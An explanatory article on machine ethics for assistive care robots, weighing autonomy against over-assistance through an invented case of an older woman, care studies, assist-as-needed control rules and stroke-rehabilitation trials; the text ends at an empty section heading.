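# Can robots judge how much help is right? Machine ethics in assistive robots

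## Assistive robots, machine ethics and what counts as an ethical machine

An assistive robot helps a person with daily living, therapy or care, through physical action or through speech and prompts. Some hold a spoon, steer a wheelchair or move a weakened arm through its exercises, while others only talk. A robot that can do a task for someone must decide whether to do it, do part of it, prompt the person, wait, or call somebody else. That decision is partly an engineering problem, since the robot must detect what the person can manage, and partly a moral one, because the outcome affects the person's health, abilities and control over their own life. Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do.

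The following case is invented. Mrs Brandt is 82, has a weak grip and mild memory loss, and lives at home with an assistive robot; a nurse is on call. One morning she struggles to button her shirt. The robot could do it for her or wait. Later that day she declines a prescribed pill, and the robot can accept her refusal, remind her again, or notify the nurse. It cannot tell for certain whether she has decided against the pill or believes she took it at breakfast.

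### Kinds of assistive robot

*Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) separates robots that help through physical interaction from socially assistive robots, which help through social interaction, for instance by keeping an older person company or encouraging exercise. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "assistive robot" for the physical kind and adds machines that a clinician operates remotely, service robots that deliver medicines or disinfect rooms, and background sensors that monitor for falls. It also notes that the categories overlap in practice. A single installation may combine a mobile robot, wall sensors and a talking screen.

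Rehabilitation devices are the most clinical assistive robots. IEEE's *Assistive robots* describes two types. One grips the patient's hand or foot and moves only that point. The other, the exoskeleton, aligns its joints with the patient's and can control each one separately. Powered wheelchairs with obstacle avoidance serve people who cannot safely drive an ordinary power chair, and a wheelchair-mounted arm can let a person with quadriplegia drink from a cup without a helper. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of such devices, also warns that a robot that misidentifies its user's goal can leave the user feeling disempowered.

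At a showcase in Seoul in September 2026, one company presented a portable feeding unit, and a university hospital presented an indoor robot that crosses 100-millimetre steps and supports patients on the way to the bathroom (The Korea Times, *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled*, 2026). Dressing is harder because cloth hides the arm the robot has to follow. The two-armed robot in *Wearing A Coat* (2026) estimated the position of the hidden arm and kept track when the wearer shifted stance between sleeves. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) reports a trial in which a robot dressed 12 people 22 times each while they moved their arms. The robot stopped when the garment covered the shoulder, when it had made no progress for more than ten steps, when the participant asked, or when the force passed 18 newtons. All 12 participants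 were between 21 and 39 years old, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the robot would dress someone like Mrs Brandt.

That gap is common. Nanavati and colleagues screened 1,981 papers and kept 87 that tested a mobile robot or a robotic arm with users; half of those involved no participant with a disability. The research concentrates on moving about, eating and housework. Dressing, bathing and managing medicines get little attention relative to the number of people who need help with them, so there is little evidence on either of Mrs Brandt's difficulties. General-purpose mobile robots for the home are rarer still. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one at work, and calls the long quest for home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream".

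### Whose goal, and which considerations

These varied robots have in common how control is divided between robot and person. *Helping People Through Space and Time*, by Newman, Aronson and colleagues, treats an assistive robot as one that chooses its own actions but takes its goal from the person. A white cane controls neither, and a conventional robot controls both. In the paper's notation, the robot and the user share a mutual state, *s*<sub>m</sub> = (*s*<sub>r</sub>, *s*<sub>u</sub>, *s*<sub>e</sub>), which combines the states of the robot, the user and the environment. Each can act to change the mutual state, and the task is complete when that state satisfies the user's goal. The robot can act before the user gives a command, in response to one, or while the user moves.

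This scheme is useful, but it assumes that the robot knows the goal, which is uncertain in the case of the shirt. If Mrs Brandt wants a buttoned shirt, the robot should close the buttons now, but if she wants to dress herself, closing them would defeat her goal. The pill adds a second difficulty because her doctor also has a goal. Newman and colleagues observe that when a robot serves several people, one of them has to set its goal, and that the choice of person may change what help the robot can give.

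Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, traces the version of medical ethics that most machine ethicists borrow to Beauchamp and Childress, who set out four principles in 1979: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Autonomy is a person's ability and right to direct their own life. (Engineers also call a robot "autonomous" when it works without supervision, but "self-operating" is clearer.) Beneficence is the duty to do a person good, and non-maleficence is the duty to do them no harm. These first three principles matter most when one robot helps one woman. Justice matters most when several people compete for one robot, as when two residents of a care home ask it for the same television remote.

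Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* applies them to a refused medicine. The robot has to secure the benefit of the drug, prevent the harm that may follow from missing it, and respect the patient's choice, which it can violate by reminding her too often or reporting her too soon. Philosophers use the term paternalism for overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The example assumes an adult who is competent to decide, and Mrs Brandt's memory loss makes that assumption somewhat less secure. If she has lost track of the morning, a second reminder lets her make a decision she did not know she was facing, but if she has considered the medicine and refused it, the same reminder starts to pressure her.

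The principles also conflict in the case of the buttons, though it seems trivial by comparison. Helping her would spare her frustration, but it may also be unkind, since people who get more help than they need can lose skills and make less effort. Beneficence therefore gives reasons both for and against helping, even before autonomy is considered.

### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

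Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguish machine ethics, which concerns what machines themselves do, from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with computers. Their case for machine ethics starts from the fact that hundreds of people contribute to a complex system, and often none of them can predict how it will act in a new situation. Designers cannot decide in advance how a machine should respond to a situation they cannot foresee, so the machine needs some ability to assess its options.

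*Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) examines a more specific argument about care at home. Robots might increase people's autonomy by letting them stay in their own homes for longer, but only if nobody has to supervise the robots all the time. An unsupervised robot will meet morally relevant situations alone, so it needs some ability to handle them. This argument is weaker if the robot can reach a nurse within minutes, because it then meets far fewer such situations alone. Sharkey prefers to avoid placing robots where they would need moral competence at all.

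How much ethics a machine would need depends on what "ethical machine" means. The philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of agent (anything that acts) in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

- An **ethical impact agent** is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations in its design, usually to do with safety or security. A cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount is one.
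- An **explicit ethical agent** represents moral considerations and reasons with them. It can handle a variety of situations and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. The robots of Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which consult ethical laws before they act, are Moor's illustration.
- A **full ethical agent** makes moral judgements, can justify them and is responsible for them. It also has the features that Moor thinks we usually attribute to agents like ourselves: consciousness, intentionality and free will. A normal adult human is the standard example.

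The dressing robot that stops at 18 newtons is an implicit ethical agent. Its designers considered injury and consent when they set the force threshold, but the robot has no representation of either. A robot that weighed the benefit of getting a sleeve on against the wearer's wish to finish the task alone would be an attempt at an explicit ethical agent.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical robots may sometimes be a matter of degree, and called explicit ethical robots "futuristic at the moment". Sharkey applied Moor's scheme to machines that researchers had already described as ethical, including a robot that blocks other robots from driving into a hole. This robot compares outcomes, but it handles only one situation and cannot justify what it does, so Sharkey suggests that "implicit" may be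 the better label. Sharkey's approach also suits the literature on care robots, where "ethical" sometimes means little more than a safety limit.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that "machine ethics" names one consistent idea. It argues that under weak versions, a machine can "have an ethics" on grounds that nobody would normally accept as sufficient, while strong versions describe machines that may not yet exist. Misselhorn makes a more modest claim. She compares an explicit moral agent to a chess program, which represents the board and selects a move by criteria that its designers did not spell out for each position. In the same functional sense, a care robot can represent its options and select among them by moral criteria. It follows its norms without reflecting on them or challenging them, and it bears no responsibility. Whether this amounts to judging a case is disputed,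 but the functional sense is enough to address the practical question of what the robot does about the buttons.

Moor also distinguishes between competence and permission, which the four kinds leave out. Even if a robot were perfectly competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, she would still be justified in wanting to decide for herself. Similarly, being able to estimate to the second when Mrs Brandt would benefit from help would not give a robot the right to touch her shirt.

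### Three ways to build moral considerations in

The simplest method needs no moral reasoning in the machine. Yale Scientific, in an account of Wallach's work, takes a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medication: while the robot's freedom of action is narrow, its designers can list the situations it will meet and program a response to each. Once they can no longer predict the situations, they need something more general. The usual names for the options are top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, the terms in the title of *Artificial morality* (2005), by the same three authors as *Why Machine Ethics?*

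A **top-down** design starts from principles and applies them to cases. Misselhorn gives the form of the inference: an action is wrong if and only if it has a certain feature; this action has the feature; so this action is wrong. For the pill, the feature might be "overrides a competent adult's refusal". The difficulty then lies in the second premise, because the robot must establish whether Mrs Brandt is competent today and whether what she said was a refusal. Designers must also choose how firmly a principle binds. Allen and colleagues contrast hard constraints, which the machine may never violate, with soft ones, which it may stretch to serve another goal. Soft constraints correspond to prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty outweighs them in the case at hand.

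The best-known top-down scheme is Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Nobody can simply code these laws, because the robot would have to recognise every form of harm, psychological as well as physical, and foresee every consequence of acting and of not acting. A robot that could do this would be a poor helper, since almost any human plan carries some risk and the first law could oblige the robot to interfere.

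Researchers continue to do serious top-down work. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) translates into logic Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law, which says roughly that people should act only on a policy they could will everybody to follow. The system evaluates an action together with its purpose. This suits care, where the same reminder can be meant to help a patient remember or to wear down her resistance. The paper also repeats a standard argument that morality cannot be learned from data alone, because facts about how people judge do not by themselves establish how anyone ought to act.

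In **bottom-up** designs, the machine learns from examples of human moral judgement and extends the pattern to new cases, with no principles written down in advance. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, a language model that learned from 1.7 million annotations of everyday situations. This approach is attractive because it is sensitive to context, which principles handle badly. Misselhorn objects that such systems are hard to predict and explain, and that it is difficult to say when one has learned enough. This is a serious defect in a home, because the person affected by the machine's mistakes may be unable to get away from it.

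**Hybrid** designs set a framework of values and use learning to adapt it to the setting. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes adding an ethics module, in which a reasoning unit handles moral reasons, to a machine that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer might fix the rule that Mrs Brandt's robot never hides a pill in her food, but let the robot learn how long she likes to work at a button before she welcomes an offer of help.

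A designer using any of the three may be tempted to have the robot call a human as a last resort, when every option carries some harm. Allen and colleagues ask whether a machine that did this would still be autonomous enough to be useful. In the pill case, notifying the nurse is also one of the options the robot has to judge. If it calls too early, it tells a third person about a refusal that may have been Mrs Brandt's to make.

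## How help becomes harmful

Help can do harm without injuring anyone, and the harm can go beyond lost skill and effort. When the robot buttons Mrs Brandt's shirt every morning, she has less say over how and when she gets dressed, even if her fingers stay nimble. If she tells it to leave the shirt alone and it carries on, it treats her as someone whose word does not count. Any of these harms can occur without the others. She might gladly hand over the buttons and still lose the skill, or the robot might ignore her once, which would wrong her without affecting her skill. Over-assistance is help beyond what a person needs or wants that diminishes their skill, effort, control or standing. A robot can also help too little, so that she struggles with the buttons, gives up and spends the day in her nightdress.

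In the design work behind *Environmental Interaction* (2026), older adults mainly wanted to remain able to stand up safely, reach for things and look after themselves without relying on others for personal care. Exercising more mattered less to them. A robot that quietly takes over a task may therefore take away the abilities its user most hoped to keep.

### What human helpers do

The classic evidence that help can make people less able comes from a study of human helpers in nursing homes. In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (Avorn and Langer, 1982), residents practised a simple jigsaw puzzle, some with hands-on help and others with only encouragement. When they later did the puzzle alone, those who had received hands-on help did worse. This was a controlled trial in which the researchers decided who got help, so weaker residents getting more help cannot alone explain the result.

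The trial did not establish why this happened. The residents who got help may have practised less, since someone else was placing the pieces, or they may have concluded that they could not manage alone. The cause matters for a robot's design. If the loss comes from missed practice, the robot can fasten Mrs Brandt's buttons on a bad morning and she can make up the practice later. If it comes from lost confidence, each offer of help may do a little damage, even when she turns it down. The result also may not apply to dressing, which, unlike the jigsaw puzzle, is something she has done every day for most of her life.

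The psychologist Margret Baltes and her collaborators observed 17 staff members and 36 nursing home residents during morning care over 23 days, recording each act and what followed it (Barton, Baltes and Orzech, 1980, *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*). They counted 1,428 acts, 563 by residents and 865 by staff. Residents mostly acted independently, while staff mostly acted in ways that supported dependence. Even when a resident had just done something unaided, staff supported dependence more often than independence. Support for dependence was also their most common response when a resident acted dependently.

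Barton and colleagues infer that staff reinforce dependence by responding in ways that make it more likely to recur, and that something else, perhaps the resident's own satisfaction, sustains independence. Their counts show which act followed which but do not prove that the staff's response caused the next dependent act. However, earlier studies had found that residents' behaviour changes when its consequences change.

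Carers may not see themselves this way. *Do nursing staff encourage functional activity among nursing home residents?* surveyed 368 nursing staff. Between 66% and 86%, depending on the activity, said they always or almost always encouraged residents to take part in their own daily care. The figure was only 11% for folding clothes or putting them away, and 45% for making sandwiches. The two studies had different staff, so both results could be accurate, but carers' reports of their own helping are weaker evidence than an observer's counts. Carers also have an understandable reason to take over, since buttoning someone else's shirt is usually quicker than waiting for them to do it. A robot with one person to look after would not have this reason unless its designers rewarded it for speed.

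A robot should not always wait for the person to ask for help. *Are Dementia Patient's Engagement Using Tailored Stimuli the Same?* tested 40 nursing-home residents with objects matched to their interests, such as a pan for someone who enjoyed a good meal. Residents benefited when somebody guided them in using the objects. Even those with apathy, a loss of motivation common in dementia, benefited, though they responded less than the others. Without stimulation, residents became less involved, especially those with apathy. The study measured engagement rather than ability, so it does not contradict the puzzle result. But it does mean that a robot that treats inactivity as a wish to be left alone would fail the people least likely to ask for anything.

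### Robots that learn one person's habits

Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, give the fullest account of how a robot might repeat the carers' pattern. A personalised robot builds a model of one individual's preferences, abilities and habits and adjusts its behaviour to fit. They worry that the person may gradually lose the capacity, opportunity or motivation to decide and act independently, which can happen without anyone forcing anything on them.

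Suppose the designers give Mrs Brandt's robot a lot of initiative and score it on how smoothly the morning goes. The robot sees her struggle with her shirt buttons on two bad days and records that she needs help. On the third day it starts on the buttons before she does. She stops reaching for them because the robot will get there first, and the robot treats this as further evidence that she cannot fasten them. Andriella and colleagues describe this loop as a general risk with user models, in which people adapt to how a robot treats them and so confirm its model of them.

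The robot's own measurements would not reveal the problem. If the designers measure engagement, compliance or efficiency, then acting early, simplifying the task and sparing the user effort all count as success. After three months the robot still buttons the shirt in under a minute, and nothing in its log shows that Mrs Brandt can no longer do it herself. She may find out only when the robot breaks down or the company withdraws it. To detect the loss earlier, researchers would have to measure people's skills and their confidence in their own abilities over a long period.

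This argument comes from a literature review and a series of workshops, two of them built around debates among sixteen experts, and not from a new experiment. One of its illustrations is an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal, which shows attachment more than lost skill. The measured effects of robots are mostly short-term. Patients in robot therapy can make less effort when the machine does the moving, and in some experiments automation weakens people's sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens. It remains unknown whether a robot in the home makes an older person less able over a year. The mechanism is plausible, though, because it requires only the pattern that Barton and colleagues counted among human staff, plus a machine that can keep helping indefinitely.

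Other researchers share the worry, which is some evidence that it is reasonable but doesn't show how often it comes true. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 papers on robots in care, education and the home. Among a robot's effects on autonomy, they list independence as a benefit and emotional attachment and physical dependency as harms. They left out papers on physical assistive technology, so their review doesn't cover robots that dress and feed people. The caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) likewise expected some robots to increase patients' independence but feared that relying on them too heavily would undermine it. They added that carers who delegate tasks to robots may lose their own skills. If so, carers would be out of practice when they have to take over from a robot that fails.

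### Help against the person's wishes

A robot's help can also be disrespectful, and this harm can be immediate, whereas losing a skill takes months. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) begin with ableism, which is prejudice and discrimination against disabled people, including false assumptions about what they can do and what they want. They use "ableist paternalism" to mean well-meant interference based solely on a person's disability. It includes giving unwanted help, talking to adults as if they were children, and dismissing their decisions on the assumption that they don't know what they need.

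They define *robot-mediated paternalism* as a robot taking part in an action meant to benefit a user who either does not know the aim or does not want it. They use the word "mediated" because a robot has no intentions of its own, so its designers have to answer for what it does. The definition covers both the robot's overall purpose and how it pursues that purpose. For example, someone may want to eat better but still object to a robot that reports every lapse.

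Ghosh and colleagues give the example of María, an older woman who has trouble with memory, vision and balance after a stroke. She lives alone and refuses both a nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives hours away, offers her a robot that will monitor her and send him alerts, but she does not want it. If Matthew imposes the robot, its mere presence is paternalistic, and so is each alert it sends without her consent. Ghosh and colleagues want mother and son to decide together. They ask what should happen if the two cannot agree, but do not answer the question. They also accept that good care sometimes means overriding a person's decision, such as when someone with dementia is about to come to harm. Their paper describes work in progress, and they had not yet produced the checklist they promise designers.

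Under this definition, a robot can be paternalistic even when it is trying to prevent over-assistance. Suppose the robot leaves two of Mrs Brandt's buttons for her to close so that her fingers keep working. If it doesn't tell her this aim, it is being paternalistic while protecting her independence. A designer can avoid this by having the robot explain itself and ask, but she may then say no.

### Whether doing it alone matters

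Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, argues against the common idea that people lose out whenever they hand a decision to a robot. His example is Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. If a robot makes the tea, she can have both. Steering the robot by remote control would give her more control, but it would take her away from her reading. By leaving the steering to the robot, she gets to do more of what she values.

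Formosa argues that a social robot can increase someone's autonomy in three ways. It can give them access to more valuable goals. It can strengthen the abilities that self-government depends on, such as critical reflection and self-trust. It can also help them choose in line with their own values, for instance by delaying a drastic command until a fit of temper has passed. But a robot can also reduce autonomy in each of these respects. Formosa adds that the person may come to depend on a company and its software updates, or that the robot may manipulate them, which is disrespectful whatever the result.

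On this view, the balance depends largely on how much the choice matters. Handing over trivial choices frees time for better things, but handing over important ones reduces a person's autonomy, even when the person agrees to it and the robot decides well. Formosa also distinguishes between designs in which the robot acts only when asked (opt in), acts unless told not to (opt out), or leaves the user no say (no way out). These categories can blur, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions uncritically, and a user who always says yes has in practice handed over the decision. His cases are imagined, so they show what could happen but not how often it does. They still apply to Mrs Brandt's shirt, where help with the buttons is like Sally's tea unless she still takes pride in dressing herself.

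Disability scholars have also argued for years that doing a task unaided is not valuable in itself. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, analysed 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology and found that researchers often write "autonomy" when they mean independence, that is, doing things without relying on anyone. Even "independent" travel in a power wheelchair relies on paved roads, electricity and somebody to maintain the chair. Jang and colleagues would replace the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" A person left to struggle alone may be independent without having chosen it, and a person who chooses to rely on others is still autonomous. Some wheelchair users in the research they review, for example, judged that using a device took more effort than it was worth and preferred to have a carer do the task.

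This seems right, and it rules out a simple policy of withholding help for the person's own good, but Barton and colleagues' findings still matter. If months of prompt help have taught Mrs Brandt to sit still while others dress her, that help is part of the reason she wants help this morning. Formosa notes that philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when people have fitted them to poor circumstances, and that they disagree about how far acting on such preferences counts as autonomous. A robot that follows her stated wishes every day could still leave her with fewer choices by the end of the year. She might accept that trade, but she can do so only if somebody has told her about it.

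### Which value should win

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, offer a definite ranking. They worked on a European project that adapted Care-O-bot, a mobile household robot, as a companion for frail older people living alone. They set out six values that such a robot should promote:

- autonomy, which is being able to set goals and choose the means to them;
- independence, which is carrying out those goals without anyone else's permission, help or resources;
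- enablement, which is having the means to do so;
- safety;
- privacy;
- social connectedness.

When these conflict, autonomy should normally prevail, even over safety.

They argue that an older adult is no less an adult than a younger one. Many younger people are forgetful or unsteady on their feet, and nobody concludes that they may not run their own lives. If an older woman would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her get up, and she should be able to switch off its reminders about the frame. A fall is more serious at 90 than at 45, but the threshold for interfering must stay high, or caution will override every choice. Similarly, a sensor that detects an untaken tablet might alert the user instead of a carer elsewhere, leaving the user free to take it or not. In Mrs Brandt's case, that means telling her about the pill, but not the nurse.

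Sorell and Draper limit this ranking. In their example, a user orders a lifting robot to drop them from a high balcony. The robot should refuse, partly because it could not normally tell whether the user was competent to make the request. It would have the same problem with smaller requests. Their framework also assumes a person whose mind is almost wholly intact, so it may not fit Mrs Brandt on some mornings.

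They find enablement harder. They suggest that a robot does not necessarily undermine a user's autonomy by declining to do what she could reasonably do herself, and that whether it does may depend on what she agreed to when the robot arrived. That helps if Mrs Brandt said in January, "Make me do my own buttons." It is less clear that this instruction should override her request for help in March, when she is cold and tired. Jang and colleagues' question would favour granting the March request.

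Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) report in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* that Draper and Sorell gave focus groups of older people and carers scenarios in which values conflicted. The groups agreed that autonomy should come first except where safety was at risk. Zhong and Schmiedel's own study concerned a robot meant to remind nursing-home residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. Its 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Every group held that a resident's refusal to attend must ultimately be respected, but all except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, then judge whether the resident is still weighing it up or has decided, and doubted that a robot could pick up the nuances.

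Caregivers raised the safety exception. Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, and one caregiver answered that certain residents cannot assess the danger, so "in this case, safety comes first". Caregivers have to search for missing residents, so they know the risk and also have a stake in avoiding it. Because the study had few participants, all in one home, it is better evidence of how these disagreements arise than of how many people take each side.

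Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes a larger but cruder poll, with 325 responses on two invented cases. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has advised her to quit, tells her care robot to fetch a drink. Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old partly paralysed by a stroke, asks for junk food. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half did if somebody else owned it. Respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision.

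Who owns the robot does not affect what alcohol does to Emma's health or whether she is fit to decide, so many respondents were apparently considering property as well as care. This is a concern when a hospital or a relative has paid for the robot, because the user's wishes may count for less for a reason unrelated to her welfare. One respondent proposed that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, which is close to what the therapist described. The compromise is attractive, but it fixes the number of refusals, whereas the therapist relied on reading the person.

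### What the robot would need to know

To give Mrs Brandt the right amount of help, the robot would need information that a camera image of her half-buttoned shirt doesn't provide. It would need a measure of her ability today, because her grip varies and last week's average may be wrong. It would also need her wishes about this shirt and some idea of how much dressing herself matters to her. It can probably learn how much it matters only by asking her at a calmer moment than when she is stuck.

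For the pill, the robot would also need to know whether she is able to make this decision now. Memory loss alone does not show that she cannot, since someone who has forgotten breakfast may still understand what the medicine is for and what happens if she skips it. How sure the robot should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A mistake about one vitamin tablet would do little harm, but a mistake about a dose of a heart drug could do a lot, so the robot would have to know which medicine she had refused.

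The effects of help over months are the hardest to determine. A robot that always helps Mrs Brandt never learns what she could have done without it, so it has to hold back now and then and see how she manages. Andriella and colleagues describe the technical side of this as a choice between acting on the current model of the user and exploring to update it. For Mrs Brandt, exploring means a morning when the robot could help but waits, and she should agree to this beforehand.

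## Adjusting the amount of help by measuring how the person is doing

Rehabilitation robots already reduce their help to measure what a person can do, some of them at every step or reach. Their designers express help as a number, such as a force in newtons, and write a rule that changes the number according to how the last movement went. Engineers use a similar number for a robotic arm's share of the steering, and a talking robot can adjust its help by moving up or down a list of hints.

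### A force that grows with error and fades without it

Therapists who retrain a weak arm or leg try to give the least physical help that lets the patient complete the movement. Engineers call the robotic version assist-as-needed control. In its simplest form, the robot sets its force for the next movement like this:

*F*<sub>next</sub> = *f* · *F* + *g* · *e*

Here *F* is the force the robot has just used and *e* is the person's error, for instance how many centimetres the foot fell short of its target height. The gain, *g*, sets how strongly the robot reacts to that error. The decay factor, *f*, lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the old force that carries over. (Engineers usually call it the forgetting factor.)

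Suppose *f* is 0.8, *g* is 2 newtons per centimetre, and a patient's foot keeps falling short by 0.5 centimetres. The error adds 1 newton at every step, while the decay removes a fifth of the force already there. Starting from zero, the force rises to 1, 1.8 and 2.44 newtons and eventually settles at 5, where the decay also removes 1 newton per step. If the error then disappears, the force falls to 4, 3.2 and 2.56 newtons, losing about half its value in three steps.

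Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule of this kind from a statement of what good help is. Their robot minimises the sum of two costs: the square of the person's next error, and the square of the robot's own next force multiplied by a weight, λ. With no weight on force the robot would do everything, and with a very large weight it would do almost nothing. They combined this with a model of the learner, whose muscle force also carries over from one step to the next and corrects for the last error. (Their equation has a minus sign before the gain, because they count a step that is too high as a positive error and the robot corrects it by pushing down. It also has a term for the size of the impairment, which they knew because they had created it.)

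The derivation ties the robot's decay factor to the person's:

*f*<sub>robot</sub> = *f*<sub>person</sub> / (1 + λ*K*²)

*K* is the stiffness of the leg. Since λ is positive, the robot's factor is always smaller than the person's, so the robot has to let go faster than the person does. Ten walkers in earlier experiments had an average factor of 0.76 and an average stiffness of 3 newtons per centimetre. With λ at 0.1, the robot's factor is about 0.4, so the 0.8 in the example above would be too high for the average walker.

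Emken and colleagues tested this on ten healthy adults. As each person walked on a treadmill, a robot pushed their left leg upwards with a force of about 6% of their body weight, which made them step too high. The same robot then helped them overcome this artificial impairment, which made their first errors much smaller, and the help shrank as they learned. It did not reach zero, partly because the robot kept correcting the ordinary variation in each person's steps. When the researchers set it to ignore errors within each person's normal range, the help faded out for all ten and returned only briefly after an unusually bad step.

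They also tried a decay factor of 0.9 on four of the walkers, and the robot cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the impairment. To check what people had learned, the researchers switched the push off without warning, since someone who has learned to press down against it will then step too low. This after-effect was much weaker in the four walkers than after practice without help. The robot measured the error in the steps that it and the walker produced together, so once it was cancelling most of the impairment, the error was small and the walkers had little left to learn from.

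The participants were healthy, aged 23 to 39, and adapted within tens of steps. Recovery from a stroke takes months, and Emken and colleagues leave open whether the same equations describe it. They also call their controller optimal only in a technical sense, because they chose λ by judgement. In simulation, the robot never reduced its help when λ was too small, and it let people make large errors when λ was too large. They add that where errors are harmless, a robot that exaggerates them may teach faster than one that reduces them. For the buttons, that would mean a robot that makes dressing harder, which might be good training but wouldn't suit someone who just needs to get dressed.

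### When the robot does the work

People often make less effort when a robot will complete the movement anyway. Engineers call this slacking, an unfortunate word because it suggests laziness. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* explains it as efficiency, since a patient may learn to supply only the force the task requires, and strong help from the robot reduces that force.

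*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) reports that people with incomplete spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when they walked in a stiff gait robot than when therapists helped them by hand. It also describes stroke patients who practised reaching with a gentler robot, built by Wolbrecht and colleagues, which learned how weak each arm was and compensated for it. The patients let the robot do most of the lifting. When Wolbrecht's team added a decay term, which gradually reduced the robot's help, the patients worked harder and their accuracy fell only slightly.

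The decay term works because it makes the robot keep testing whether the person still needs help. If *f* is 1, the robot holds its force steady once the error reaches zero, even if the error is zero only because of that force. An early program for MIT-Manus, a robot that trains the arm after a stroke, had this property. With *f* below 1, the robot reduces its force a little after each good movement, and the error comes back unless the person replaces the lost force. Other designs wait for the patient to start a movement before helping, but Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer warn that a patient can push just hard enough to trigger the robot and then let it do the rest.

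Not all patients slack when a robot helps them. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* reports on two patients whose robot did not have to increase its help over five trials. Effort can also depend on how the robot helps. In *Patient-cooperative control increases active participation of individuals with SCI* (Duschau-Wicke, Caprez and Riener, 2010), 11 people with incomplete spinal cord injuries tried four modes of a gait robot in a single session and participated more actively when it yielded to them.

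Decay relies on people trying harder when they see an error, a limitation that matters outside the clinic. The same error can come from a patient who cannot try harder, one who has lost heart or one who would prefer the robot to do it, and the robot responds to each with the same force. These studies found that people slack while the robot is helping, but they do not settle whether slacking leaves people less able afterwards, as hands-on help did in the nursing-home puzzle trial.

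### What the stroke trials found

The largest clinical test of this technology had disappointing results. Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019), in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, randomly assigned 770 stroke patients with moderate or severe loss of arm function to one of three treatments at four British centres. One group trained on MIT-Manus for 45 minutes three times a week for 12 weeks, on top of usual care. A second spent the same time practising everyday tasks with a therapist or therapy assistant. The third received usual care alone.

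The robot did assist as needed. According to the trial's protocol, which Rodgers, Shaw and colleagues (2017) published under the same title, the robot moved each patient's arm rhythmically for the first two weeks. After that, it let patients try each movement first and helped only if they could not reach the target. It adjusted its power to each patient's performance. The therapists aimed for more than 700 movements a session.

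After three months, 44% of the robot group had improved enough to meet the researchers' definition of success, compared with 50% of the task-practice group and 42% of the usual-care group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Poor attendance doesn't explain the result, since the typical patient in the robot group attended 35 of the 36 sessions. The robot group scored slightly better than the usual-care group on a test of basic arm movement, but were no better at using the arm. They did slightly worse on everyday activities than the task-practice group. Robot training was also the most expensive option, at £5,387 per patient over six months, compared with £3,785 for usual care.

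Earlier evidence had looked better. A 2018 Cochrane review of 45 trials with 1,619 participants, cited by Rodgers and colleagues, found that robot training improved arm function and daily activities. However, many of those trials measured "function" with the same test of basic movement, and another review found no advantage when the comparison group got an equal amount of ordinary therapy. *Robot assisted training offers little useful improvement in severe arm weakness*, a summary from NIHR, which funded the trial, says that people with milder weakness might respond differently.

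RATULS compared whole treatments and did not vary the decay factor, so it cannot show whether another setting would have worked better. Few trials compare one control rule with another. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer cite two in which a fairly rigid gait robot helped stroke patients much less than therapists did, which suggests that the rule can matter. But RATULS is probably more useful for what it shows about the choice of goal. The robot trained patients to reach towards targets, without gripping or pinching anything, while the task-practice group worked on up to four goals that each patient had helped to choose. Even if a robot gives the right amount of help with a reaching exercise, the patient may still be unable to do up a shirt.

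### Sharing the steering

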